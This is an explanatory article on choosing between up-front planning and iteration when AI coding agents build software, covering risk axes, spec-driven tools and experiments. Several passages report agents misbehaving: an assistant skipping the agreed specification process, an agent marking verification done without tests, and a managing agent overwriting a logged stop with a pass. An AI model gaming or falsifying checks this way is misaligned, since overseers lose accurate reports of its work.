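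Larger changes also took only hours. The assistant advised against putting the scoring rules in one central place, so every screen kept its own copy. That same afternoon Weber added a second way of grading, and about fifteen screens began to show wrong or empty results without warning. She had the rules moved into a single module that night. In a second project, Weber and the assistant replaced the whole user interface in a few hours. Boehm wanted teams to avoid such structural changes through early architecture work. Weber and colleagues claim only that the curve can flatten for changes that preserve existing behaviour, provided that a strong set of tests takes little effort to maintain.

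Their division suggests a compromise for the refund tool. The client can state the approval rule and the ban on double refunds at the start, and decide the layout of the monthly report after seeing a version. Suppose that, in the illustrative model, this takes six hours of specifying and 2.5 rounds. If each round takes two hours to evaluate, the total is 11.5 hours, almost as low as for the loose specification. If each round takes ten hours to evaluate, the total is 31.5 hours, lower than for either of the other approaches.

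Weber and colleagues found that evaluation, not coding, limited their progress. This is surprising, because Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so she could judge each version as soon as it appeared. The main problem was that checks were missing or tested the wrong thing. On the fifth day the assistant went ahead without following the agreed process, and only five of 39 code changes came with a written specification. After Weber blocked it from changing the main version of the code directly, 22 of 27 changes had one.

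Several faults also got past the automated tests. In one feature, the language model's answer was cut short and the screen stayed empty. The tests could not detect this because they used a stand-in for the model. The most serious fault made changes to one exam appear in another. Several hundred tests failed to detect it, and Weber found it only by using the system.

In the cost model, skipping a check makes a round look more efficient but raises the chance that the client accepts wrong work. A client who counted only evaluation hours would have thought the fifth day very efficient.

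Few clients work in conditions as favourable to iteration as Weber's. She did not have to explain her needs to anyone or wait for an answer, and according to the report, gains are likely to be smaller where evaluation requires other people. She also had training in software engineering, which she needed to diagnose failures and put the system on a server. Both projects had the same developer, who also helped write the report, and both used models from the same family. The report does not give the hours spent on evaluation, so readers cannot tell how far the project was from a break-even point like the one in the model.

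## Which projects suit planning first and which suit iteration

Weber's grading system was easy to build by trial because it was a small program whose only developer was also its user. Barry Boehm and Richard Turner looked for a general way to recognise such projects in their book *Balancing Agility and Discipline* (2003). They called the conditions in which an approach works best its "home ground". Agile methods work best with small teams, fast-changing requirements and a customer close at hand. Plan-driven methods, which settle and document requirements and design early, work best with large teams, stable requirements and software that must not fail.

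### Boehm and Turner's five axes

Boehm and Turner rate a project on five axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Centre of the chart: iterate | Outer edge: plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | People on the project | 3 | 300 |
| **Criticality** | Worst loss a fault could cause | Comfort | Many lives |
| **Dynamism** | Requirements that change in a month | 50% | 1% |
| **Personnel** | Developers' skill with methods | 35% can adapt a method; nobody can only follow set steps | 15% can adapt a method; 40% can only follow set steps |
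| **Culture** | People who prefer freedom to fixed procedures | 90% | 10% |

The axes run outwards from a common centre. The team marks the project's position on each axis and joins the marks into a five-sided shape. A small shape around the centre means the project suits iteration, and a large one near the edge means it suits planning. If the shape is small except for one spike, the team can iterate but needs to deal with the risk on that axis. The area of the shape is not a score, because a step on one axis has no fixed equivalent on another. The steps within an axis are also uneven, with size marked at 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 people.

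The personnel axis grades people by skill level. *Balancing Agility and Discipline* (Underwood, 2015), a slide summary with the same title as the book, lists the levels. People at Level 3 can break a method's rules to fit a new situation, those at Level 2 can tailor the method, and those at Level 1 can carry out its steps after training. People at Level −1 may have technical skill but are unwilling or unable to collaborate or follow the method. Agile teams need many people at the upper levels because they make decisions throughout the project, while plan-driven teams need them mainly for the design.

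### Mixing the two approaches

Many projects fall between the two home grounds, so in *Using risk to balance agile and plan-driven methods* (2003) Boehm and Turner also proposed a procedure for combining the approaches. According to Underwood, they ask whether applying more of any given process would be riskier than applying less.

*Architected Agile Solutions for Software-Reliant Systems* (Boehm, Lane and Koolmanojwong, 2010) gives a five-step flowchart for choosing between agile and plan-driven work. The team first rates the risks of the project's environment, of an agile approach and of a plan-driven one. If it is unsure of a rating, it gathers more information, for example with a prototype. If one approach is clearly less risky, the team chooses it. If neither is, the team designs the system so that the parts likely to change are separate from the rest, then iterates on those parts and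 plans the others. Finally, it fits the milestones to the main risks and adjusts the balance between planning and iteration as the project runs. On the refund tool, the client could iterate on the monthly report and plan the code that sends money.

Boehm (2002), in *CMMI and the Balance of Discipline and Agility*, judges how much planning is enough by risk exposure, the same kind of expected loss as in the cost model above. More planning reduces the exposure from oversights and rework but increases the exposure from delay, and the best amount minimizes the total. Boehm's curves, which are sketches rather than plots of data, show that the best amount of planning is lower when rework is easy, because each oversight takes less work to fix.

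This supports the argument that quick rework reduces the need for planning, but only for the part of the loss that is rework. Suppose a badly planned refund tool would cause 100 hours of rework and wrong payments equivalent to 20 hours of work. An agent that cuts the rework to one hour reduces the total loss from 120 hours to 21. If the wrong payments were equivalent to 5,000 hours, the same agent would reduce the loss only from 5,100 hours to 5,001, so the client should plan almost as much as before.

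### Cockburn's grid and Cynefin

Cockburn (2000), in *Selecting a Project's Methodology*, had already sorted projects by the number of people involved and the worst damage a defect could do. His four levels of damage are loss of comfort, discretionary money, essential money and life. He labels each category with a letter and a number, so D6 covers projects with up to six people where a defect could lose discretionary money. Cockburn puts invoicing systems at the discretionary money level, and a refund tool for one shop fits there too. At the Central Bank of Norway, he found a 35-person project to keep the banking system running on 1 January 2000 and a three-person project for a tool to track purchase requests. He thought it obvious that no single method suited both.

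Cockburn uses the grid to decide how much coordination and control a project needs, not when the client should state the requirements. Larger groups need more roles, documents and reviews, and more dangerous systems need stricter ones. A team can meet both demands and still deliver working versions often, as the developers of the space shuttle's flight software did. High criticality therefore always justifies more checking, but it doesn't always mean the client must settle every requirement in advance. However, the team can't rely on later versions to repair dangerous faults. Boehm and colleagues consider a promise to fix a fault by next month acceptable when it causes discomfort, but not when it affects safety.

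Cynefin is a management framework that sorts situations by how people can find out what causes what. In *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, Snowden and Boone (2007) compare a complicated situation, where analysis can find at least one right answer, to a Ferrari, which an expert mechanic can take apart and reassemble. They compare a complex situation, which people understand only in retrospect, to a rainforest. In complex situations, they advise leaders to run experiments that are "safe to fail" and build on what works. The framework also has simple situations, where established practice supplies the answer, and chaotic ones, where leaders must act before they can analyse anything.

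Boehm and Turner's dynamism axis measures how fast requirements change, while Cynefin concerns whether analysis could have found them in advance. The two can differ, since a need may stay the same for years before anyone discovers it. Snowden and Boone class order processing and loan payments as usually simple, which suggests that the refund calculation is simple too. Connecting it to several banks is complicated. Whether easy refunds lead more customers to cancel is a complex question, and the ticket seller would have to try them to find out. An agent could build the experiment in an afternoon, but the seller might have to wait a season for the result.

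One project can thus contain several kinds of situation. In *The new dynamics of strategy* (2003), Kurtz and Snowden warn against treating everything as complex, because ordered and unordered parts occur together. Boehm and Turner similarly advise dividing a system instead of choosing one approach for all of it.

### How much evidence supports the criteria

Much of this advice is expert judgement. Cockburn based his principles on several dozen project interviews and his own work designing methods, and he calls the divisions in his grid "arbitrary but plausible". Kurtz and Snowden developed Cynefin through action research, in which researchers form their ideas while working with the organisations they study.

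The size axis has better support, because Boehm's figures on early architecture work are based on data from real projects. However, those figures depend on lines of code, while the axis measures the number of people, and agents weaken the link between the two.

Simulations add little evidence about which projects suit planning first and which suit iteration. *"Sampling" as a Baseline Optimizer for Search-based Software Engineering* (2016) uses a model of agile teams based on Boehm and Turner's factors, with scenarios that Boehm proposed. The model assumes that mission-critical software costs more, so its results cannot confirm this.

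Gren, Wong and Kristoffersson (2019), in *Choosing agile or plan-driven enterprise resource planning (ERP) implementations*, compared the criteria with real choices. They surveyed the managers of 21 projects that installed SAP's business software, ten of them agile and eleven plan-driven. SAP saw no obvious choice between the two approaches for any of these projects. The managers' ratings of how likely the requirements were to change, and how many were unknown at the start, did not differ significantly between the groups. Managers of the agile projects did report more dissatisfaction with the previous development process, and they tended to give cost a higher priority.

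A sample of 21 could easily miss real differences. SAP regarded all the projects as successful, so the survey cannot show whether choosing the wrong approach does harm. Gren and colleagues conclude that the choice is fairly clear for projects at the extremes but hard to make early for those in between. They also found no empirically validated selection criteria in the literature.

Some criteria contradict each other. Subhajit Datta's index, which Gren and colleagues describe, recommends a waterfall approach for projects with low scores, and a project scores lower if a malfunction would do little damage. Boehm and Turner treat low criticality as a reason to iterate. Shore disputes their treatment of stable requirements in *Balancing Agility and Discipline*, a response to their book. In his experience, designing continuously costs less even when requirements are stable, because it produces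 simpler designs.

The evidence for the culture axis is similarly uncertain. *A Framework of Critical Success Factors for Agile Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found support for a flexible organisational culture but still presents it as one of 21 "hypothesized" factors. The axes are therefore more useful as a list of risks to consider than as a formula.

### Revising the axes for agents

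**Size.** Boehm and Turner count people because people have to coordinate. By that count, one person directing 20 agents is a tiny project. Small teams have advantages. Cockburn describes a Chrysler project that 26 people failed to deliver before eight of them started again with Extreme Programming and succeeded within a year. But 20 agents working at once can make incompatible choices, such as using different meanings of "cancelled". The revised axis should count the people who must agree on the result, plus the agents working at the same time on connected parts. Replacing people who would otherwise have to coordinate with agents moves a project towards iteration on this axis, though less than the headcount suggests.

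**Personnel.** An agent may write code as well as an expert, but Boehm and Turner's levels also describe how people work with a method. An agent that marks bookings "refunded" without paying anyone behaves like a developer at Level −1, even if its work on the next task is excellent. Boehm and Turner usually answer a shortage of skill with more planning. That helps a willing beginner, but an agent that games its task can game a detailed specification too. Agent skill should therefore count towards building speed, and the personnel axis should rate the people who judge the work.

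**Culture.** Asking whether an agent prefers freedom or order makes little sense. But agile teams also rely on unwritten knowledge, which a client cannot count on an agent having. Project instructions, examples, past decisions and tests have to take its place. The revised axis measures how much of the organisation's unwritten practice someone must put into words before the agent can work well, which favours more writing at the start. Instructions also need enforcement, as Weber found with her assistant.

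**Dynamism.** If 5% of requirements change each month, about a third will have changed by the end of an eight-month project, but almost none will have changed if an agent finishes in a day. Fast building therefore helps planning as well as iteration. Organisers will still change their refund terms just as often, so the revised axis should measure change per month of use rather than change during building.

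**Criticality.** This axis does not move, because a customer who receives the wrong refund loses the same amount whoever wrote the code.

These revisions leave out two important differences between projects. *Context Adaptive Agility* (Little, 2005) set a precedent for adding factors. It extended Boehm and Turner's list with factors such as gaps in a team's knowledge of the subject, then grouped all the factors under complexity and uncertainty.

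For agents, the first factor to add should be **checking time**, the time competent people need to decide whether a version is right. When building took months, checking was a small part of each cycle. Garg argues in *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* that AI coding assistants have moved the bottleneck from generating code to verifying it. In the cost model, slower checks were enough to make the full specification faster.

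**Reversibility** also needs its own axis. It describes how much of the damage from a fault the client can prevent or undo after the tool has acted, whereas criticality describes how much damage the fault could do. The client can often increase reversibility without changing the tool's purpose, for instance by holding payments for a day. A task made reversible in this way is close to what Snowden and Boone mean by an experiment that is safe to fail. Someone must also notice faults in time, so reversible payments help little if nobody compares them with the bookings.

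### One refund tool, two clients

Suppose the events manager of one ticket shop directs a single agent to build a tool that prepares a list of refunds, which the manager checks before sending any money. At a payments company, three engineers direct 20 agents to build a refund tool that serves 2,000 merchants and sends refunds automatically. In both cases, about 10% of the requirements change each month.

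The scores below are illustrative. They run from 1 at the centre of the chart, which favours iteration, to 5 at the edge, which favours planning. In the original scores, only people count towards size, but the agents count as expert developers.

| Axis | Shop, original | Shop, revised | Company, original | Company, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Criticality | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
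| Dynamism | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Personnel; revised: people who judge | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Culture; revised: unwritten practice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cost of checking | – | 1 | – | 4 |
| Reversibility | – | 1 | – | 5 |

On the original axes, the two projects differ by one step in criticality, because a serious fault could threaten the company's essential funds. Both would get much the same advice, which is to iterate, with extra care at the company because of that difference.

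The advice for the shop stays the same under the revised axes. Its manager knows the refund policies, can check a version in about two hours and can delete a wrong refund before it goes out. The company's engineers understand payments but not every merchant's policy, and accountants, compliance staff and merchants' representatives also have to agree. A full check against bank records takes days, and the money may be gone before anyone notices a fault.

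The company still has a reason to iterate, because merchants' needs keep changing. Under Boehm and Turner's procedure, it would therefore divide the tool. It should specify the ban on double refunds, the approval limits and the accounting records before building, and put the code for them behind a fixed boundary. Agents can then produce successive versions of the merchants' screens and reports. The company must provide any controls or records the law requires, whatever the scores are.

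The advice for the shop can change too, even if the code doesn't. If the manager lets the tool send refunds overnight, its reversibility score might rise from 1 to 4, while its scores on the original five axes stay the same. The manager should then write down and test the rules on double refunds and approval before switching on automatic payment. Conversely, the company could leave more to learn from a working version if it limited the first release to a few merchants and held each refund for a day.

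## Spec-driven development with coding agents

A payments company that decides on a rule against double refunds before building has to put the rule where its agents will read it. If an engineer only types it into a chat, colleagues and later agents will not see it. Spec-driven development keeps the rule in a text file beside the code. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found such files in more than 73,000 public code repositories on GitHub. Almost all of the files date from 2025 or later.

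People had to write Royce's long specifications themselves, but a coding agent can draft one in ordinary prose in minutes and then build the software from it. This would shrink the specifying time in the cost model, but someone still has to read the draft and decide whether it is right.

### One requirement in three tools

Developers can write requirements as free text or in a fixed sentence pattern. One set of patterns is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which Alistair Mavin and colleagues published in 2009. In EARS, the rule against double refunds could read:

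> If the bank has already paid a refund for a booking, then the refund tool shall send no further money for that booking.

"If … then" introduces an unwanted situation, "when" an event such as a cancellation, and "while" a lasting state. The writer has to name both the condition and the response. This wording also lets a customer try again after a failed payment. But a writer can follow the pattern and still miss a condition. If a customer clicks twice before the bank has paid anything, the rule doesn't apply. The client needs another rule: "While a refund payment for a booking is pending, the refund tool shall hold any further request for that booking."

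Kiro (from Amazon), Spec Kit (from GitHub) and OpenSpec (from Fission AI) each take a requirement through a series of files.

| | Kiro | Spec Kit | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What to build** | `requirements.md` | `spec.md` | `proposal.md` and a change specification |
| **How to build it** | `design.md` | `plan.md` | `design.md` |
| **Steps for the agent** | `tasks.md` | `tasks.md` | `tasks.md` |
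| **Permission to continue** | Client approves each phase | Client starts each step | None required |
| **After building** | Team keeps updating the feature's specification | Team decides | Tool merges the change into a permanent specification |

Kiro numbers the requirements, and each task lists the numbers of the requirements it serves. If the double-refund rule is number 1.2, the design file might explain where the refund tool looks up earlier payments, and a task such as "check the payment record before calling the bank" would end with a reference to 1.2. The client can run one task at a time and inspect the changes.

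Spec Kit begins with a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change, such as a rule that no code may send money without recording it. Each new piece of work then gets a numbered folder. Checklists in the folder's files track the questions the client still has to answer. However, Böckeler (2025) points out in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* that an AI model interprets these checklists and may not follow them.

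OpenSpec keeps the specification of each change separate from the specification of the whole system. If the refund tool already works and the client wants to add the festival policy, the change specification contains only the new or altered requirements. Once the agent has finished, OpenSpec merges them into the permanent specification for refunds and archives the change. The permanent specification then contains both the double-refund rule and the festival policy, so an agent that reads it before rewriting the calculation should be less likely to break either.

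### How long a specification lasts

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three levels of spec-driven development:

- **Spec-first:** someone writes a specification before building and uses it for the task at hand.
- **Spec-anchored:** the team keeps the specification afterwards and edits it whenever the feature changes.
- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the specification, and an agent generates the code from it.

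When she tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025, she judged both to be mainly spec-first, although GitHub described specifications as living documents. The advice on using the tools has since changed or become clearer. Agarwal and colleagues report that Kiro now keeps one continuing specification per feature, and that Spec Kit's documentation has left the choice to the team since June 2026.

Böckeler's example of spec-as-source was an early version of the tool Tessl, which marked its code files with a warning not to edit them. She generated code several times from the same specification and got different results, so she kept making the specification more precise. The approach reminded her of model-driven development, an older method of generating code from diagrams or formal languages. That method never caught on for business software, partly because it was too rigid. She worries that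 spec-as-source could be just as rigid and also unpredictable.

Her experience shows a weakness in the idea that clients can simply regenerate software when their needs change. The first refund tool might retry failed payments even though nobody asked for this. A regenerated version may not, and nothing in the specification would show that the retries were missing.

### The argument over waterfall

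Zaninotto, founder of the software company Marmelab, called the practice a return of the waterfall model in *Spec-Driven Development* (November 2025). In one example, a developer wanted an app to display the current date, and Spec Kit produced eight files and 1,300 lines of text. Developers have to search such documents for basic mistakes, and they review code twice because the technical specification already contains code. In another case, an agent marked a task called "verify implementation" as done after writing instructions for manual testing but no automated tests.

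Zaninotto prefers to pick the riskiest assumption about a product, have an agent build the simplest experiment that tests it, and repeat. He built a 3D sculpting tool this way in about ten hours, with short, often vague prompts and no specification. Some prompts led to dead ends, which he considers acceptable when building takes little effort.

The sculpting tool suited this method because he could see most faults on the screen and a bad version harmed nobody. A fault such as a double refund is harder to spot. Böckeler's experience, however, supports his complaint about length. She asked Kiro to fix a small bug and received four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She would also rather have reviewed code than all the text that Spec Kit produced.

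In *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall* (April 2026), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who writes for Kiro's blog, responds to the charge that spec-driven development is a return to waterfall. He agrees that teams rarely know all the requirements at the start, and thinks they probably should not write the whole specification before building. In his account, teams revise the specification repeatedly, and agents change the code to match. In his view the greatest advantage is that an agent with a clear specification can build and test for a long time without a person checking each step. Longer unsupervised runs, however, leave the client more to judge at the end. Brooker says that teams working this way have gained the most speed, but gives no figures.

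*SDAD* openly defends a "faster" waterfall-style discipline, which keeps the sequence of phases and sign-offs while agents shorten the work in each phase. It argues that an agent with a complete specification works best in one uninterrupted pass, because changes midway disrupt the information it is using. It therefore recommends freezing the requirements until the pass ends. In its main example, the cost of a large module falls from about $60,000 to $600, but these figures are the paper's own estimates, not project data.

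The building pass in that example takes 15 minutes, so the requirements are frozen for far less time than under the old military standards. A ticket seller who changed their mind would only have to wait for the agent to finish. Zaninotto, Brooker and *SDAD* all allow requirements to change between passes. They disagree more about how much an agent should build before a person looks at it. Other researchers have run controlled tests comparing giving agents all the requirements at once with giving them in stages.

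### What developers do with their specifications

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google compared the advice of companies and developers who make spec-driven development tools with what developers do. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 repositories. Many of those repositories might contain homework or brief experiments, so they looked more closely at 266 that had at least ten GitHub stars and at least ten commits (recorded sets of changes) that changed their specifications. OpenSpec accounts for 78% of the files in this smaller sample, so the figures describe its users best.

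Most toolmakers wanted specifications to state what to build and leave how to build it to other files. But an estimated 77.6% of specifications in the sample contained implementation detail, based on an AI model's classification of 1,000 documents. Interviewees added detail when they doubted the agent's ability or when it lacked knowledge, such as how the company's internal systems connect. Three-quarters of the specifications with implementation detail named specifics such as functions, files or library versions, which can go out of date when someone reorganises the code, even if the required behaviour, such as the rules for refunds, stays the same.

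Only one commit was recorded for 81.5% of the specification files. This figure overstates neglect because the records lose a file's earlier history when someone moves or renames it, and OpenSpec moves every completed change into an archive. Among OpenSpec's permanent specifications, which teams are supposed to update, 47% had only one recorded commit.

A single person had written 98.3% of the files, and bots had written more than two-thirds of the comments on specific lines. GitHub cannot show who read a file without commenting. In the interviews, though, most people who used the tools but had not built one said they read only parts of the specifications or left the review to other agents. Nearly all participants relied mainly on tests that agents had written. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three. For example, an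 agent that takes "cancelled" to mean only "cancelled by the customer" could deliver a refund tool that passes every test but doesn't issue refunds when an organiser cancels a concert.

Participants who did read the drafts sometimes noticed decisions they had not yet made. They still revised specifications when they saw from working code what was missing, and some who had only a vague idea built a prototype first. In a few organisations, specifications also helped people outside the development team. One product owner said they could now see what the developers were doing.

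Keeping a specification and its code in agreement was a common problem. If the specification requires human approval for refunds above $500 but the agent sets the limit at $1,000, Agarwal and colleagues call the mismatch implementation drift. If the client later raises the limit to $1,000 and the agent changes only the code, the result is spec decay. An automated check can find the mismatch in both cases, but a person has to say which limit is right.

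Developers also skipped specifications for many of the changes that cause decay. They used specifications mostly for new features and fixed small bugs by prompting the agent directly. One participant said there was no time for the full process when a live system needed urgent repair. As projects grew, developers had more to check. A small change could affect ten other features, and one participant said they would not read a thousand changed lines from a single operation. Participants who had introduced the method to their teams on their own often met resistance.

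### Whether specifications improve results

Li and colleagues' experiment with freelance jobs showed that agents do better when they have the relevant requirements, but there is much less evidence that a sequence of specification files helps. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a test by Yubin Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of scenarios. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what it was and was not authorised to do, but it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without that statement. A client could get this benefit by adding a paragraph to the prompt.

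Most of Agarwal and colleagues' participants said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from that of AI models improving at the same time. One team reported on Reddit that spec-driven development used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not prove that the code was better.

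*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scored the specifications of 114 repositories for qualities such as clarity and completeness. In the top third, a median of 11.8% of commits fixed bugs, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. But a code-analysis program found almost the same number of bugs per thousand lines in both groups. The better-specified projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 for the others, so they may simply have had more people to write specifications and maintain the code. Every project in the study used specifications, so it cannot show how they would have done without them.

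In a larger study, B. Hill examined 88,052 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill classified a pull request as spec-driven using signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in its description. A refund fix linked to a one-line bug report might therefore count, while a change built from a `spec.md` file that the pull request doesn't mention might not. Hill's measure reflects how well developers document a change and cannot isolate the effect of giving an agent a specification file.

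Abdo and Brom examined the logs of nine projects they had run themselves with the coding agent Claude Code, including software, books and their own paper. In their workflow, the client approves each document before the next stage. A managing agent then gives tasks to other agents and, after each block of tasks, checks for changes to files that the tasks did not list. By the time of the study, the agents had finished 288 of 581 planned tasks. The managing agent reported unlisted changes in 11 of 247 checks, six of them caused by file-synchronisation software. The rules required it to stop work each time, but work stopped only four times.

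In one case the managing agent recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The stop stayed in the log only because the script edited the wrong row. On first review, a separate reviewing agent reported blocking problems in 15 of 20 documents, but nobody established how many were real defects. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the workflow improved anything, but it does show that a written rule gives weak protection when the agent it restrains also runs the check and records the result.

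In *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*, Shafin, Rafi and colleagues (2025) directly compared coding straight from a task description with a waterfall process. They gave AI models 100 tasks, each to write a Python class, a unit of code that groups related functions. In the waterfall process, one agent wrote requirements, another a design, a third the code and a fourth the tests, followed by up to three rounds of fixes. With the waterfall process, the number of classes that passed every benchmark test fell from 35 to 21 for GPT-4o mini and from 46 to 32 for DeepSeek-V3, but rose from 21 to 22 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

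The three models are much weaker than current ones, and the tasks already described every function and gave examples, so a requirements document could add little. The coding agent also worked from the design document instead of the original description, so the earlier agents may have lost or altered details. Testing helped most clearly. Without it, DeepSeek's total dropped further to 19 and Claude's to 17. The experiment is evidence against making agents act out a series of phases when the task is already clear. It provides little evidence on whether it helps when a client writes down a rule that the agent could not have known.

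Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come mainly from developers working out what they want before they delegate. They propose testing this by giving agents the same tasks with a specification, with one that the developer has written but withheld, and with none. If the ticket seller gets an equally good refund tool after writing the specification without showing it to the agent, thinking through the refund rules matters more than giving the agent the file.

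## Giving agents requirements all at once or in stages

Suppose the ticket seller already knows that large refunds need approval and that festivals have their own refund policy. The seller can put both rules in the first request, or ask for simple refunds, try them, and then add the rules. Many people work in stages like this. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a set of 75 coding tasks with a simulated client, cites large studies of coding sessions that suggest most tasks start without every requirement stated.

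The second premise of the easy-rework argument is that working versions reveal requirements nobody stated. This helps the client only if the agent can still implement those requirements correctly when they arrive late. Controlled experiments on this seem to conflict. Staged requests lowered success by more than a third in one study and raised it by more than a quarter in another.

The experiments differ in how complete the agent's information is at the start, how much it has to build at once, and whether anyone tells it what has failed. In all of them, the researchers fixed the final requirements beforehand and scripted or simulated the client. The experiments therefore show how agents handle late requirements, but not whether a working version helps a person discover new requirements.

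### Answering before the information is complete

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions for short tasks, such as writing a Python function, into fragments. One task is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the staged version, a simulated user first asks only when the boy will be ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds how fast the boy works, how many snowballs he needs and how quickly they melt.

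Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower in the staged version, even though it allowed several attempts and ended as soon as a model gave a correct answer. Rewording does not explain the loss, because the models kept about 95% of their original score when the researchers put the same fragments into one message as a bulleted list. In the staged version, the models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too soon, and then rely on that answer even when later messages contradicted it.

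The models also became less consistent. Scores in their best runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Restating the requirements helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93 with complete instructions and 59 with fragments. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the lower score to 77, while repeating all earlier fragments in every message raised it only to 65.

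These models were answering questions in a chat. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying the 39% figure to coding agents, which can run tools, read compiler errors and change files that persist between messages. It treats the study as evidence that models commit to early assumptions, and recommends restarting an agent from a single, up-to-date specification when requirements have changed. That specification should mark which questions are still open, because a summary can easily state a guess as a requirement.

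*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models, some of them working as agents on real code. A scripted user added details, corrected earlier ones and switched between related tasks over up to seven messages, always ending with the original request. Of 50 problems from public software projects, GPT 5.5 solved 80% this way and 86% when it received the request in one message. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84% and 86%, a difference of one problem, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 76% both ways.

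Three other models solved none of the problems in the staged version, though they had solved between 56% and 84% in the single-message version. One of them, GPT 5.1, used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching the code. DeepSeek had twice that limit, which may have helped it. On school mathematics, GPT 5.5's score still fell from 99% to 80.5%. Running the code may help agents notice a bad early guess, but the two sets of problems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

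*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar spread among systems that look up documents before answering. They were generally less accurate when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all its accuracy. With some search methods, merging the conversation back into one question restored all the lost accuracy.

### Asking first or asking along the way

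On Li and colleagues' freelance jobs, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 75 tasks when given complete requirements and 49 when it had questioned a simulated client. Much of the gap comes from questions the agent never asked. The client answered only what the agent asked, and a second AI system checked each reply. Depending on the model, agents had fully uncovered an average of 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they stopped asking.

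A few unmet requirements are enough to fail a task. The software Luna built after asking questions met 83% of the individual requirements but passed fewer than half the tasks. A refund tool that correctly handles single tickets, group bookings and festivals still doesn't meet its client's needs if it can refund a booking twice.

Li and colleagues also let two models ask questions while coding, instead of only beforehand, and both did worse. Luna passed 26 tasks instead of 49, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13 instead of 39. Both also gave less accurate answers when the researchers quizzed them about the requirements. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers as they switched between asking questions and coding. Agents that could ask later may also have started with less information and put off questions that they then never asked.

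The real conversations behind these tasks partly support asking early, since most of the missing requirements came out in the first quarter of the conversation. But nearly a third came later, and the timing of the messages does not show whether the freelancers had already begun coding. Li and colleagues chose jobs with at least eight milestones, so the real clients probably received work in stages, whereas the benchmark allows only one delivery. Some of the later requirements may have come from clients who had just tried a partial delivery.

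### The same requirements by a different route

Late information may do less harm if the agent waits for all of it. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote several histories of a request for each of five tasks from public software projects. The histories for each task ended with the same requirements, and agents saw a full history before they could write any code.

If one of the tasks were the refund tool, the direct version would say that festival customers get half their money back. Another version would first ask for full refunds everywhere and then replace that rule. The others would repeat the rules, spread them over several messages, or add a temporary rule and then cancel it.

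On average, agents succeeded about as often with the direct request (78.8%) as with the other four histories (78.7%). Wu and colleagues then grouped runs that shared the same task, model, agent software and repetition number. The agent succeeded with the direct request in 100 complete groups, but in 35 of those it failed with at least one of the other histories.

Ordinary variation between runs could explain most or all of these failures, because an agent that receives the same request twice may succeed once and fail once. Suppose an agent that has succeeded once has a 10% chance of failing on any further run, whatever the wording. The chance of at least one failure in four further runs is then:

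**1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%**

That is almost exactly the proportion Wu and colleagues observed. The actual failure rate in the four histories was 51 out of 400, or about 13%. If those failures had been independent, about 42 groups would have contained at least one, more than the 35 in the study. The figure can therefore be explained without assuming that agents have any special difficulty with revised requirements.

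To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same agents the direct request four more times and count the failures. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that runs vary and that their control conditions do not provide this baseline. The history with the most failures, 19, repeated the requirements without changing any. Repetition might shift an agent's attention, but this result gives little reason to blame replaced or cancelled rules in particular. The study also has only five tasks, and technical problems left 83 of its 210 groups incomplete.

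Either explanation adds to the doubts that Böckeler's experience raised about regenerating software. A client would have to check each new version against every rule, including those that hadn't changed.

### Building in one go or in steps

In the experiments on freelance jobs and request histories, agents delivered their work once. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied how much agents had to build at once. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, contains 61 tasks in existing open-source projects, with each task divided into two to eight stages. In one task, the agent first adds a menu for creating connected shapes to the drawing program Excalidraw. It later adds arrows that follow a shape when someone drags it, and then blur effects. Earlier requirements still apply, and tests hidden from the agent recheck them at every stage.

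Twelve models attempted each task under three conditions, with the same final requirements and tests:

- **Everything at the start:** the agent receives all the requirements and works in one session.
- **Staged requests:** the agent receives the requirements stage by stage, with one session for each request.
- **Staged requests and failure reports:** when a stage fails its tests, the agent also receives a description of the problem and has up to two attempts to correct it.

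| | Everything at the start | Staged requests | Staged requests and failure reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tasks passed, all models** | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| **Tasks passed, GPT-6 Astra** | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| **Tasks passed, Grok 4.6** | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
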